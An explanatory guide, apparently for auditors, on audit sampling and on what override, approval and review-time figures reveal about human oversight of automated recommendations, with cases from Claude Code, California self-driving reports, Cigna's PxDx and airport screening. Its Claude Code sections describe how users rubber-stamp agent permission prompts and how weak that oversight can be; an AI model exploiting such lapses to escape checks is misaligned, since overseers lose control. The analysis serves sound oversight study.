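Suppose one record in the sample fails. The manager says that a trainee misunderstood the instructions and has since left, so the auditor sets the failure aside and passes the control. If she would have accepted a similar explanation for any single failure, she is in effect passing every sample with at most one deviation. If the true deviation rate is 5%, the control will pass 19% of the time under that rule. She may still report 95% confidence, but her risk of wrongly passing the control is about four times what she planned.

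ISA 530 allows an auditor to set aside an *anomaly*, which IAASA defines as a deviation or misstatement that is "demonstrably not representative" of others in the population. Under the standard, this should be extremely rare, and the auditor must do additional work to establish, with a high degree of certainty, that the problem doesn't affect the remaining items. The auditor must still consider any uncorrected error that an anomaly has left in the accounts. AS 2315 doesn't mention anomalies.

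The standard is demanding because finding a failure in a random sample is strong evidence that there are others, even before anyone looks into the cause. If only one of the agency's 120,000 records had failed, a random sample of 60 would have had a 1 in 2,000 chance of including it.

A deviation with an unusual cause should generally still be counted. *Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (AICPA, 2017) points out that an error with an unusual cause may still indicate other unusual errors. Suppose the agency's records fail for 50 different reasons, each affecting 0.1% of them. The overall deviation rate is 5%, and a sample of 60 will contain about three failures, probably all with different causes. The manager could truthfully say that each cause is rare, and an auditor who excluded failures for that reason would report no deviations.

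A convincing case for an anomaly needs evidence about the other records. For example, a database may have failed for ten minutes on 3 March, and the server's log may show that it processed only four applications in that time. If the auditor reads all four and confirms that the fault never recurred, she can reasonably set the failure aside. To treat the trainee's misunderstanding as an anomaly, she would have to read all his cases and find out whether anyone else had misunderstood the same instructions.

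Even legitimate corrections can bias the result if the auditor re-examines only the decisions she marked wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sampled decisions are wrong. She correctly identifies 45 of them but also marks 10 good decisions as wrong. The agency disputes all 55 findings, and she withdraws the 10 false alarms. Her estimate is now 4.5% instead of the correct 5%, because nobody rechecked the 945 decisions she passed, which include five errors.

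This has happened in SNAP. FNS's *SNAP QC Update*, a memo from the US agency that oversees the programme, lists extra scrutiny of error cases as an example of a biased practice. While it investigated, the agency withheld bonuses that states had earned for their 2014 error rates. It expected the national rate, 3.66% in 2014, to be between 4% and 7% the following year. The benefits auditor can reduce this bias by having a second person re-read a random share of the records she passed, as well as those she failed.

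### Enlarging the sample after a failure

An auditor may be tempted to explain failures away because a strict sampling plan often rejects good controls. If caseworkers forget to open the file only 1% of the time, a sample of 60 cases still has a 45% chance of containing at least one failure.

One solution is to weaken the claim. A single deviation in 60 records gives an upper bound of 7.7% on the deviation rate, which might be acceptable if the auditor has other evidence. In GAO's version, for samples of 45, an auditor who hoped to rely heavily on a control can still rely on it moderately after one deviation, but should conclude after two that it isn't working.

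Another solution is to plan for a failure from the start by reading more records. The table compares four plans for a tolerable rate of 5%:

| Plan | Chance of passing if the true rate is 5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Read 60, allow no deviations | 4.6% | 55% |
| Read 60, explain away one deviation | 19% | 88% |
| Read 93, allow one deviation | 5.0% | 76% |
| Read 61 and pass if all are clean; after exactly one deviation, read 61 more and pass if those are clean | 5.0% | 72% |

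Both larger plans pass good controls much more often than the strict plan, with almost no extra risk of passing a bad one. With the two-stage plan, the auditor also usually reads fewer than 93 records, and about 81 on average if the true rate is 1%.

The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that most of the seven large firms it reviewed plan for no deviations when testing controls, but two allow staff to plan for one in controls that operate many times a day. Staff who plan for one must test 40 items instead of 25. By my calculation, a control with a true deviation rate of 10% would pass a 25-item test with no deviations about 7% of the time, and a 40-item test with at most one about 8% of the time. If staff tested only 25 items and explained away one deviation, the control would pass 27% of the time.

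Enlarging a sample is riskier when the auditor had not planned to. Suppose she finds one deviation in 60 records, reads another 60 and finds none. For one deviation in a sample of 120, a standard table gives a 1.6% risk that a control with a true deviation rate of 5% would produce so few deviations. But she would also have passed the control if the first 60 records had been clean, so it had two chances to pass, and the real risk is 5.3%. If she is willing to add 60 records up to three times, and consults the standard table after each addition, the risk rises to nearly 9%. GAO therefore tells auditors not to use its ordinary tables for a sample they have enlarged after finding too many deviations, and recommends consulting a sampling specialist first.

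The auditor should therefore write down four things before she opens any files:

- the number of deviations that will lead her to enlarge the sample
- how many records she will add
- the result that will count as a pass
- the point at which she will stop

The reviewer should draw the extra records by continuing the original random sequence. GAO requires auditors to use the same random starting number when they expand a sample to test compliance with the law.

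The HHS Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud in US government health programmes, has used a rule of this kind to review healthcare companies' billing. The reviewer draws 50 random items. If the net financial error rate is 5% or more, the rule requires a review of the company's systems and a larger sample, big enough to estimate the overpayment to within 25% with 90% confidence. Because the error rate is measured in money, one large error could trigger the further review while several small ones might not. The benefits agency would do better to count wrong decisions, because a small payment may matter a great deal to the person who needs it.

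The auditor may want to finish reading a sample even after it has failed. If she stops at the second deviation, she knows that the control failed her test but has only a poor estimate of how often it fails. GAO suggests continuing if she needs that estimate to judge how serious the problem is.

### When one failure calls for a wider search

A larger random sample gives a better estimate of how often decisions go wrong, but most of the people affected will still be outside it. If a failure has a cause that could have affected other cases, the auditor should look for those cases directly. When several deviations share a feature, such as a location or a period of time, IAASA suggests identifying every item with that feature and testing them all.

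*Characteristics of Audit Sampling* notes that computer systems process information consistently unless somebody changes them, which is why auditors sometimes test a fixed automated rule only once for each type of transaction. By the same reasoning, one failure of such a rule suggests that it failed in every similar case. Suppose a sampled applicant lost her housing support because the upload software rejected a payslip with an accented letter in the file name. The agency should then check every application with such a file name. A language model is less predictable, because a small change in the input can produce a different recommendation. If it misreads one irregular income, the agency should check all applicants with irregular incomes, not just those with nearly identical payslips.

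One failure should also be enough to justify a wider review if it caused serious harm or looks deliberate. The PCAOB says finding an intentional irregularity ordinarily requires broader consideration than finding an error. If a caseworker records a phone call he never made, the auditor should read his other cases, even if the overall deviation rate is well below her limit.

The failure stays in the original sample after the search. Suppose the agency finds 900 applications with accented file names and corrects them all. The auditor should not then remove that group from her sample and report that the other 59 records are clean. Removing the group that contains a sample's only failure always leaves a clean sample, so doing this is another way of explaining the failure away. If she wants to make a claim about the other 119,100 decisions, she should draw a new sample from them.

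### What "no exceptions noted" means

Audit reports often contain the phrase "no exceptions noted", where an exception is a deviation. It means that the auditor applied a particular test to particular items and reported no failures. It doesn't mean that the rest of the log had no failures, or that the true failure rate is below any particular limit. If the test was whether a caseworker opened the file, passing it doesn't show whether the decision was right.

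The phrase can also hide choices the auditor made. She might write it after reading 300 clean records, after replacing 12 missing files, or after accepting that the only failure was a trainee's mistake. A reader therefore needs to know how many items she drew, how many she couldn't test, how many she replaced and why, and whether she excluded any failures.

A fuller statement for the benefits agency might read: "We drew 300 of the year's 120,000 logged decisions at random and replaced two test entries. The agency could not produce the files for 12 of the sampled decisions. We confirmed nine of those decisions from other evidence and counted the other three as deviations. We found no errors in the remaining 288. The deviation rate in the sample is 1.0%, with a 95% upper bound of 2.6%."

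## What counts as an override and what the override rate means

Even an auditor who has accounted for every missing file can misread the agency's 2% override rate. The rate depends on what the agency counts as an override, and caseworkers who check every case carefully can end up with the same rate as caseworkers who barely look.

### Five ways of overruling a system

| What the person does | Example at the benefits agency | What the log usually contains |
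|---|---|---|
| Rejects a recommendation | A caseworker grants support that the model recommended refusing | An override record |
| Edits it | He keeps the grant but raises the monthly amount | An override record, or only the final amount if the software overwrites the first one |
| Interrupts an agent | He stops an AI agent while it is closing a batch of cases | The time of the stop, perhaps without a reason |
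| Reverses the decision later | The appeals team grants in July what the agency refused in March | An entry in the appeals database |
| Works around the system | He phones the applicant and has her resubmit with different figures | Two ordinary recommendations and no override |

The agency's override rate depends on what it counts as an override, even when the model's recommendations are the same. Suppose 1,500 of the agency's 2,400 overrides are rejections and 900 are edits. If the agency counted only rejections, its override rate would be 1.25%. If it counted both and added 1,800 refusals that it reversed after appeals, the rate would be 3.5%. Adding 3,600 resubmitted applications would bring it to 6.5%.

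The override rate also depends on which recommendations the agency divides by. Suppose the model recommended 30,000 refusals and caseworkers overrode 2,100 of them, a rate of 7%. If they also overrode 300 of 90,000 recommended grants, the rate for grants is 0.3%, and the rate for all 120,000 recommendations is 2%. Caseworkers may be checking refusals closely and accepting grants with little review, but the agency can't see this difference from the overall rate alone.

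Workarounds are the hardest to count, and they may involve the strongest disagreement. A caseworker who thinks the model is very bad at assessing self-employed applicants may stop rejecting its recommendations and coach them on how to fill in the form instead. In the log, he then seems to agree with the model almost all the time. The auditor can look for traces, such as the same person applying twice in a week with slightly different figures.

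An override also doesn't necessarily mean the model was wrong. The applicant may have lost her job the day after the model made its recommendation.

### California's disengagement reports

California's rules for self-driving cars illustrate how much the override rate can depend on the definition of an override. The old rules required companies testing these cars in the state to report *disengagements*, occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, typically because the human test driver takes over.

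Apple's cars drove almost 80,000 miles in California in 2018 and disengaged about once every 1.1 miles. BloombergQuint's *Apple's Autonomous Cars Need Much More Human Help Than Its Rivals* gives 5,205 miles per disengagement for Cruise and 11,017 for Waymo. Apple told the state that it expected to focus future reports on "Important Disengagements", according to AppleInsider's *Apple's self-driving vehicles disengage for safety more frequently by design*. By that narrower definition, its cars had disengaged 28 times in 56,135 miles since July 2018, or once every 2,005 miles (MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019)). Apple's two figures differ by a factor of about 1,800. Some of the gap may come from the dates, since the 2,005-mile figure leaves out the first part of the year.

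Fortune (2021) reported that Apple's cars disengaged once every 118 miles in 2019. That is about 100 times better than once every 1.1 miles, but 17 times worse than once every 2,005 miles. Choosing the right comparison requires knowing which takeovers Apple counted in 2019.

The figure rose to 145 miles in 2020, and Fortune took this as a sign that the technology had improved. But the comparison is based on 64 disengagements in the first year and 130 in the second. If they were independent events, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18% of the time.

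Companies could also test elsewhere. BloombergQuint noted that Arizona and Florida attracted them partly by not requiring such disclosures. Apple had an obvious reason to criticise the reports, but Waymo, which had much better results, criticised them too. Waymo (2019) had just halved its rate of disengagements and still argued for judging safety by a wider range of data.

On 28 April 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted rules that dropped disengagement reports. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the old rule covered any deactivation of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones, and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now have to report a test driver's takeover only if it responds to a *system failure*, meaning a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons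 for the Modified Regulatory Text* acknowledges that industry had asked for this change. Companies must also report hard braking and cars that get stuck (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*), though the exact duties depend on the type of permit.

The DMV had a good reason to abandon the old count. A company could improve its figure by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which a regulator should not encourage. But the new definition may exclude some of the most informative takeovers, the ones closest to a caseworker correcting a wrong recommendation. The California DMV's draft rules limit system failures to malfunctions that prevent reliable driving "on a sustained basis". If a car in working order misjudges one cyclist and the driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned.

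### Agencies with the same override rate

Even with an agreed definition of an override, the override rate doesn't show how accurate the model is. Two hypothetical agencies, North and South, each handle 120,000 applications and override 2,400 recommendations, a rate of 2%. North's model is wrong in 2% of cases, and its caseworkers catch every error. South's model is wrong in 10% of cases, and its caseworkers overturn recommendations almost at random.

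The override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the model's error rate. The *catch rate*, *c*, is the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers override, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations they override by mistake. For North, the equation gives 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 2%. For South, it gives 0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.02, which is also 2%, so the override rate alone can't determine *e*, *c* and *f*.

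It helps to add a third agency, West, whose model is as bad as South's but whose caseworkers never overturn a correct recommendation:

| | North | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 2,400 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 2,400 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 2,160 | 0 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 13,920 | 9,600 |

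South would make fewer mistakes if it abolished human review, because its caseworkers introduce nine errors for each one they correct.

An auditor can identify South by re-reviewing five random overrides. Only 10% of South's overrides are justified, so the chance that all five are justified is 1 in 100,000. But this test can't distinguish West from North, since every override in both is justified. To tell those two apart, she has to review recommendations that caseworkers accepted. About 8% of those accepted in West are wrong, so a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one error. Estimating how many errors a whole agency has missed takes more work than telling these three agencies apart.

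### Accuracy or deference

An organisation with a 2% override rate will usually present it as evidence that its model is accurate. This can be reasonable, since most applications may be easy, and caseworkers who know the rules and are free to disagree will have little to correct if the model is good. A regulator who treated every low rate as suspicious would penalise the best systems and might push caseworkers to overturn correct recommendations.

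The opposing argument is that agreeing is easier. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the model, whereas one who rejects it has to defend his own judgement. He may also stop looking for errors if he has rarely found any. An override rate that was low in January because the model was good may therefore still be low in December after the model has got worse.

Several comparisons would help an auditor decide between the two explanations:

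| Comparison | If the model is accurate and caseworkers check it | If caseworkers defer to it |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline and clear-cut recommendations | Many more overrides among borderline ones | Similar rates |
| Caseworkers who receive similar cases | Similar rates | Large differences, with some people almost never overriding |
| Quiet and busy hours | Little difference | Fewer overrides when the queue is long |
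| Periods with and without a known fault in the model | More overrides during the fault | No change |
| Cases decided before and after seeing the recommendation | Caseworkers mostly agree with the model either way | They disagree much more often when they decide first |

The second comparison needs only the log and arithmetic. If 200 caseworkers are each randomly assigned 600 recommendations and each overrides 2% of the time, they will average 12 overrides each. The chance that a given caseworker has none is 0.98^600, or about 1 in 180,000. If ten caseworkers have none, they are behaving differently from their colleagues.

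The last comparison is the most direct but not conclusive. Caseworkers who decide first may make the same mistakes as the model, for instance because both rely on the same outdated rule. If their decision differs from the model's, someone still has to find out which was right.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code

People can supervise AI agents in more than one way, and different measures of supervision may lead to opposite conclusions. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default. Users could switch to full auto-approval, and they could interrupt it at any point.

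Anthropic looked at all interactive sessions by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and compared users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Anthropic measured interruptions as a share of turns instead of sessions. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

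Anthropic's explanation is that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. A new user who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because he can stop an action before it happens. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can oversee an agent without approving each action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Someone who saw only the approvals might conclude instead that users were becoming careless, or, from only the interruptions, that they were becoming stricter.

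That is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations, several of which Anthropic itself raises. The default was to ask for permission, so some of the rise in auto-approval may only reflect people changing a setting to suit their preferences. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Interruptions may be levelling off among the most experienced users, but Anthropic has too little data on them to be sure.

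Anyone who signed up after 19 September and had 750 sessions by the time the study appeared must have averaged at least five a day. Occasional users can't have reached that level, so part of the difference may come from who the heavy users are rather than what experience taught them. The study also doesn't measure whether people interrupted at the right moments, so it can't establish that their supervision was effective.

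Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5%, the user had changed their requirements. An auditor who counted every interruption as an agent error would therefore greatly overstate the number of errors.

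She would make a similar mistake if she counted every pause as an override, because Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of its stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches, and a user who picks one isn't overruling Claude.

Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A caseworker who receives a wrong refusal can't test it that way. Anthropic cautions that people may move away from step-by-step approval more slowly, or differently, in fields where checking the output takes as much expertise as producing it.

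The study has less detailed evidence on other companies' agents, because Anthropic had only separate tool calls from them. Claude judged that a human was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. These figures are upper limits, because checks by Anthropic's staff showed that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

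One result suggests that fewer interventions can reflect better work. Among Anthropic employees, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of an AI company may not be typical users.

### How often users approve permission requests

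Six months later, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported the more worrying finding that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The company suggests that many users approve them by reflex.

The 97% alone doesn't establish this. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly careful user who rejects only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9% of prompts. It is more revealing that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to push back on something they have read. But a plan may contain more to disagree with than a single command does.

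Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks and didn't know what the researchers were measuring. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

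The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Each tester received only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people and may partly reflect who gets through 50 prompts rather than fatigue. Anthropic was also making a case for its own product, auto mode. Still, these weaknesses would have to be very large for the true catch rate to be reassuring when the measured rate was 13.6%. An ordinary approval log would not have shown how few dangerous commands the testers caught.

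The 97% also leaves out actions for which no prompt appeared. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. 62% of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can change files or run programs. If the log counted the unprompted actions as approvals, the approval rate would be higher.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In auto mode, an automated check blocks some actions that a person might have rejected. These blocks aren't overrides, because no person made the choice. So the number of human rejections could fall sharply between July and September even if people supervise the agent as carefully as before.

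### Forms that make agreement easier

The design of a form can also reduce overrides. The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) that recommends people for immigration decisions or enforcement. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes internal documents that the campaign group obtained through information requests. According to the documents, officials have to write an explanation if they reject a recommendation but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

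The second rule gives officials more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than to undo an acceptance. If the log keeps only the final choice, this will lower the recorded number of rejections even if officials initially reject just as many.

The Home Office disputes the implication that it steers officials towards accepting IPIC's recommendations. In a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, it says that IPIC only makes recommendations, that the department encourages staff to reject inappropriate ones, and that there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. Privacy International is concerned partly about different pressures, from backlogs and targets for completing casework.

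Neither side's evidence includes the acceptance rate or a comparison with a form that treats both choices alike, so the size of the effect is unknown. The form also makes the log less informative, because officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons, according to lawyers quoted by Privacy International. Someone reading those records can't tell whether an official considered the recommendation or accepted it automatically.

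Requiring caseworkers to give a reason every time would probably produce thousands of entries reading "agree". The benefits agency could instead ask for a reason after every rejection and after one in 20 acceptances, chosen at random once the caseworker has clicked. That would add about 5,900 explanations a year, or 29 for each of its 200 caseworkers, and would give the auditor some evidence about the decisions that caseworkers accept.

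### Quotas

Targets for the override rate can distort it in either direction. Suppose the agency's managers worry that 2% looks like rubber-stamping and tell everyone to override at least 5%. A caseworker with 600 recommendations a year then needs 30 overrides. If she sincerely disagrees with 12, she has to find 18 more, and the safest choice is to make trivial edits to recommendations that were already correct. The override rate rises to 5% without anyone catching another error.

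Speed targets, by contrast, discourage overrides when accepting is quicker. Debby Day, a former doctor at the American health insurer Cigna, reviewed cases that nurses had flagged for denial. She says her managers pressed her to work faster and threatened to fire her if she didn't improve her numbers. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, she also claims that a dashboard logged review times and that speed affected raises and bonuses. Cigna denied using the scores to track individual doctors. It described her as a disgruntled former employee and said it expects thorough and objective reviews, according to a newsletter by ProPublica's Shepherd.

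### Review time and the Cigna case

Many logs record how long a reviewer spent on a case, which seems to help distinguish careful agreement from deference. The best-known example is an older dispute over Cigna software that the company says is not AI.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, software used by the health insurer Cigna. It checked each medical bill against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would cover the procedure, and sent mismatches to the company's doctors. Former employees said that the doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said that signing 50 took 10 seconds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

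Cigna replied that PxDx is simple software that matches codes. It covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and the review happens after treatment. The software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and doctors review the rest. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. The patients suing Cigna say in the same filing that the doctors rubber-stamped the denials.

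If the figure is right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on 300,000 denials. They can't have read the patients' records in that time, so any claim that they had would be false. The denials could still have been correct, because checking whether two codes match takes no medical judgement. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PxDx, says it identified claims that the company had a right to deny. Whether Cigna was legally required to give patients a fuller review can't be determined from the time the doctors spent.

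A code check can miss that a test was medically necessary. Cigna, for example, refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal on appeal, partly because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been medically necessary. A log of Cigna's own reviews would contain two doctors agreeing with the software and no override.

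Later reversals are a poor substitute for a catch rate because few people appeal. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that is right, appeals could reverse at most 5% of the denials, even if every denial was wrong.

An average also doesn't show how reviewers divided their time among cases. Suppose a doctor approves 98 of every 100 denials in a batch at 0.2 seconds each and spends 50 seconds on each of the other two. Her average is 1.2 seconds, the same as that of a doctor who glances at every case for 1.2 seconds. The auditor should ask for the full list of times and whether the doctor ever refused to sign. ProPublica's figures count denials, but not how often a doctor disagreed with the software.

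No court has settled the dispute. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed the patients' main claim but let part of the case proceed, because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care (Courthouse News). In August 2026 the two sides proposed a timetable that would have them still arguing in March 2027 over whether the case can go ahead as a class action (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)).

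At the benefits agency, an auditor should first work out how long the required check takes. If a housing application has six pages of payslips, a caseworker who accepted a refusal after four seconds didn't read them on that screen. He might have read them earlier in another program, so the auditor should also check when he opened the documents. Long times are much weaker evidence, because twenty minutes may mean that he studied the payslips or that he left the case open while he got a coffee.

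## Errors that reviewers and auditors miss

Review times can show that a caseworker didn't read a file, but neither they nor the override log can show whether the recommendation he accepted was wrong. Suppose an auditor re-reads all 2,400 of the agency's overrides and finds that the caseworkers were right in 1,920 of them. She then knows that the model made at least 1,920 errors. But nobody has rechecked the 117,600 recommendations that caseworkers accepted, which could contain no errors or tens of thousands.

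### Re-reading accepted decisions

To estimate the model's error rate, the auditor needs new judgements of random samples of both overridden and accepted recommendations. For example, she could draw 300 overridden and 600 accepted recommendations, shuffle them, and give the files to experienced caseworkers who had no part in the original decisions.

This re-review should be blind, so that readers see the application but not the model's recommendation, the first caseworker's choice or the group the file came from. Someone who knows that a colleague accepted a refusal may be inclined to accept it too. The readers should also be free to contact applicants and employers, because the file can lack evidence, such as a payslip that failed to upload.

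The auditor then compares the readers' decisions with the model's:

| | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations in the year | 2,400 | 117,600 |
| Recommendations re-reviewed | 300 | 600 |
| Model was wrong | 240 (80%) | 18 (3%) |
| Projected errors in the year | 1,920 | 3,528 |

The model made about 5,448 errors, an error rate of 4.5%. Caseworkers caught 1,920 of them, a catch rate of 35%. The 95% intervals are about 3.5% to 6.2% for the error rate and 26% to 46% for the catch rate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 18 errors the auditor found among the accepted decisions, each of which represents 196 errors in the log. If the auditor had read 2,400 accepted decisions and found the same rate of errors, the interval for the catch rate would be about 30% to 41%.

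The re-review also showed that caseworkers were wrong in 60 of the 300 sampled overrides, which projects to 480 correct recommendations overturned. If every justified override led to the right decision, human review reduced the agency's wrong decisions for the year from 5,448 to 4,008. That is a reduction of about a quarter, although caseworkers caught more than a third of the original errors.

An auditor who forgot to scale each group up to its full size would get a very different catch rate of 93%, because caseworkers caught 240 of the 258 errors in her sample.

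Medical researchers call this mistake *verification bias*. Doctors order biopsies mostly for patients whose scans look abnormal, so they seldom learn which normal scans missed a cancer. The standard correction, by Colin Begg and Robert Greenes, is the same calculation as the auditor's. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Applying each group's biopsy results to all its patients gives about 117 cancers, of which the scan caught about 67, or 57%.

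The correction assumes that within each group, the patients who had a biopsy are like those who didn't. The auditor meets this assumption by drawing decisions at random. If she instead used accepted decisions that applicants had complained about, she would greatly overestimate the number of errors in the rest. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes an extension to several screening tests, which would suit an agency where a supervisor checks some decisions after the caseworker.

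Cronin and Vickers mainly argue that the correction is unstable when the sample contains few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected catch rate would have been 87%, and if they had found none, 100%. They cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% because the researchers had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

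The benefits auditor would face the same problem if she read only 60 accepted decisions. With a true error rate of 3%, she would have a 16% chance of finding no errors and concluding that caseworkers caught everything. If she found one error, she would estimate a catch rate of 49%, and if she found two, 33%. Even if she found none, up to 4.9% of accepted decisions could still be wrong, so the catch rate could be as low as 25%.

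### Planted errors

The other way to measure a catch rate is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have done this for decades with *threat image projection*, which regulators in many countries require (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). The software occasionally adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It records whether the security screener spots the item and immediately tells them whether it was planted.

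The best evidence on whether this works comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between 2015 and 2019, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to smuggle real prohibited items through in their bags. Screeners who spotted more planted images also did better in the covert tests, so the images are useful for comparing people or periods. But screeners caught only 79% of the smuggled items, a lower share than of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who spots 90% of planted images shouldn't be expected to spot 90% of real threats.

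Even the 79% isn't the catch rate for real attackers, because the airport chose the items and how hard they were to find.

Planted images that look fake probably explain only a small part of a gap like the one Buser and colleagues found. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners looked for threats in 600 planted images. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. The researchers estimate that without these images, screeners at the airport that supplied the study's images would miss 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

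Planting can also change how people work. The screeners knew that the airport was monitoring them this way, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and real bombs almost never do, so adding false ones to about 3% of bags is partly meant to keep screeners alert. This is good for security, but the results can't show how screeners would perform without the planted images.

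At the benefits agency, the auditor could plant 400 wrong recommendations over a year. If caseworkers overrode 140 of them, the catch rate would be 35%, with a confidence interval of about 30% to 40%. To get similar precision from re-review, the auditor would need to check about 2,400 accepted decisions, because most of them contain no error.

The weakness of this method is that the auditor chooses which errors to plant. If she turns clear-cut grants into refusals, caseworkers will catch more of them than of the model's own mistakes. Errors that an earlier re-review found, with the names and dates changed, are a better source, but they leave out any kind of error that the re-review couldn't detect. The software would also have to block letters on planted cases and exclude those cases from the agency's override rate.

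She shouldn't use the results to judge individual caseworkers, because with 400 planted cases, each of the agency's 200 caseworkers would see about two. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, and that more were needed if the results would affect someone's job.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Planting errors in child protection cases would be unethical, but a software fault once did something similar by accident. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a tool to help staff decide whether to send an investigator when someone called about possible child abuse or neglect. The tool used public records to give each family a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, it marked the investigation as "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval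 to decline it.

The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries had wrongly returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. Staff chose to investigate 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those marked mandatory by mistake.

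Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. When it was between 11 and 15, they sent investigators to almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that staff had good reasons. But they did much less to correct scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

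De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could look up the original records, including the facts that the tool had read as zero. Staff had also made these decisions for years without a score. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged staff from checking the records.

This doesn't establish what share of the errors staff caught. A decision can be right even when the score is wrong, because a family may need a visit for reasons that the score leaves out. Staff may also not have noticed the errors. Families with inflated scores were at lower risk on average, so staff would have investigated fewer of them just from listening to the call. Most of the miscalculations were small, and some of the differences arose only because the records had changed before the researchers recalculated the scores.

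The study is also now mainly of historical interest, because the tool it examined displayed a single number. More recent studies of other reviewers have found very different catch rates. The rate was 79% in the airport's covert tests, while 13.6% of Anthropic's paid testers rejected a dangerous command. The agency therefore has to measure its own reviewers' catch rate instead of using either figure.

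### Why appeals are a biased sample

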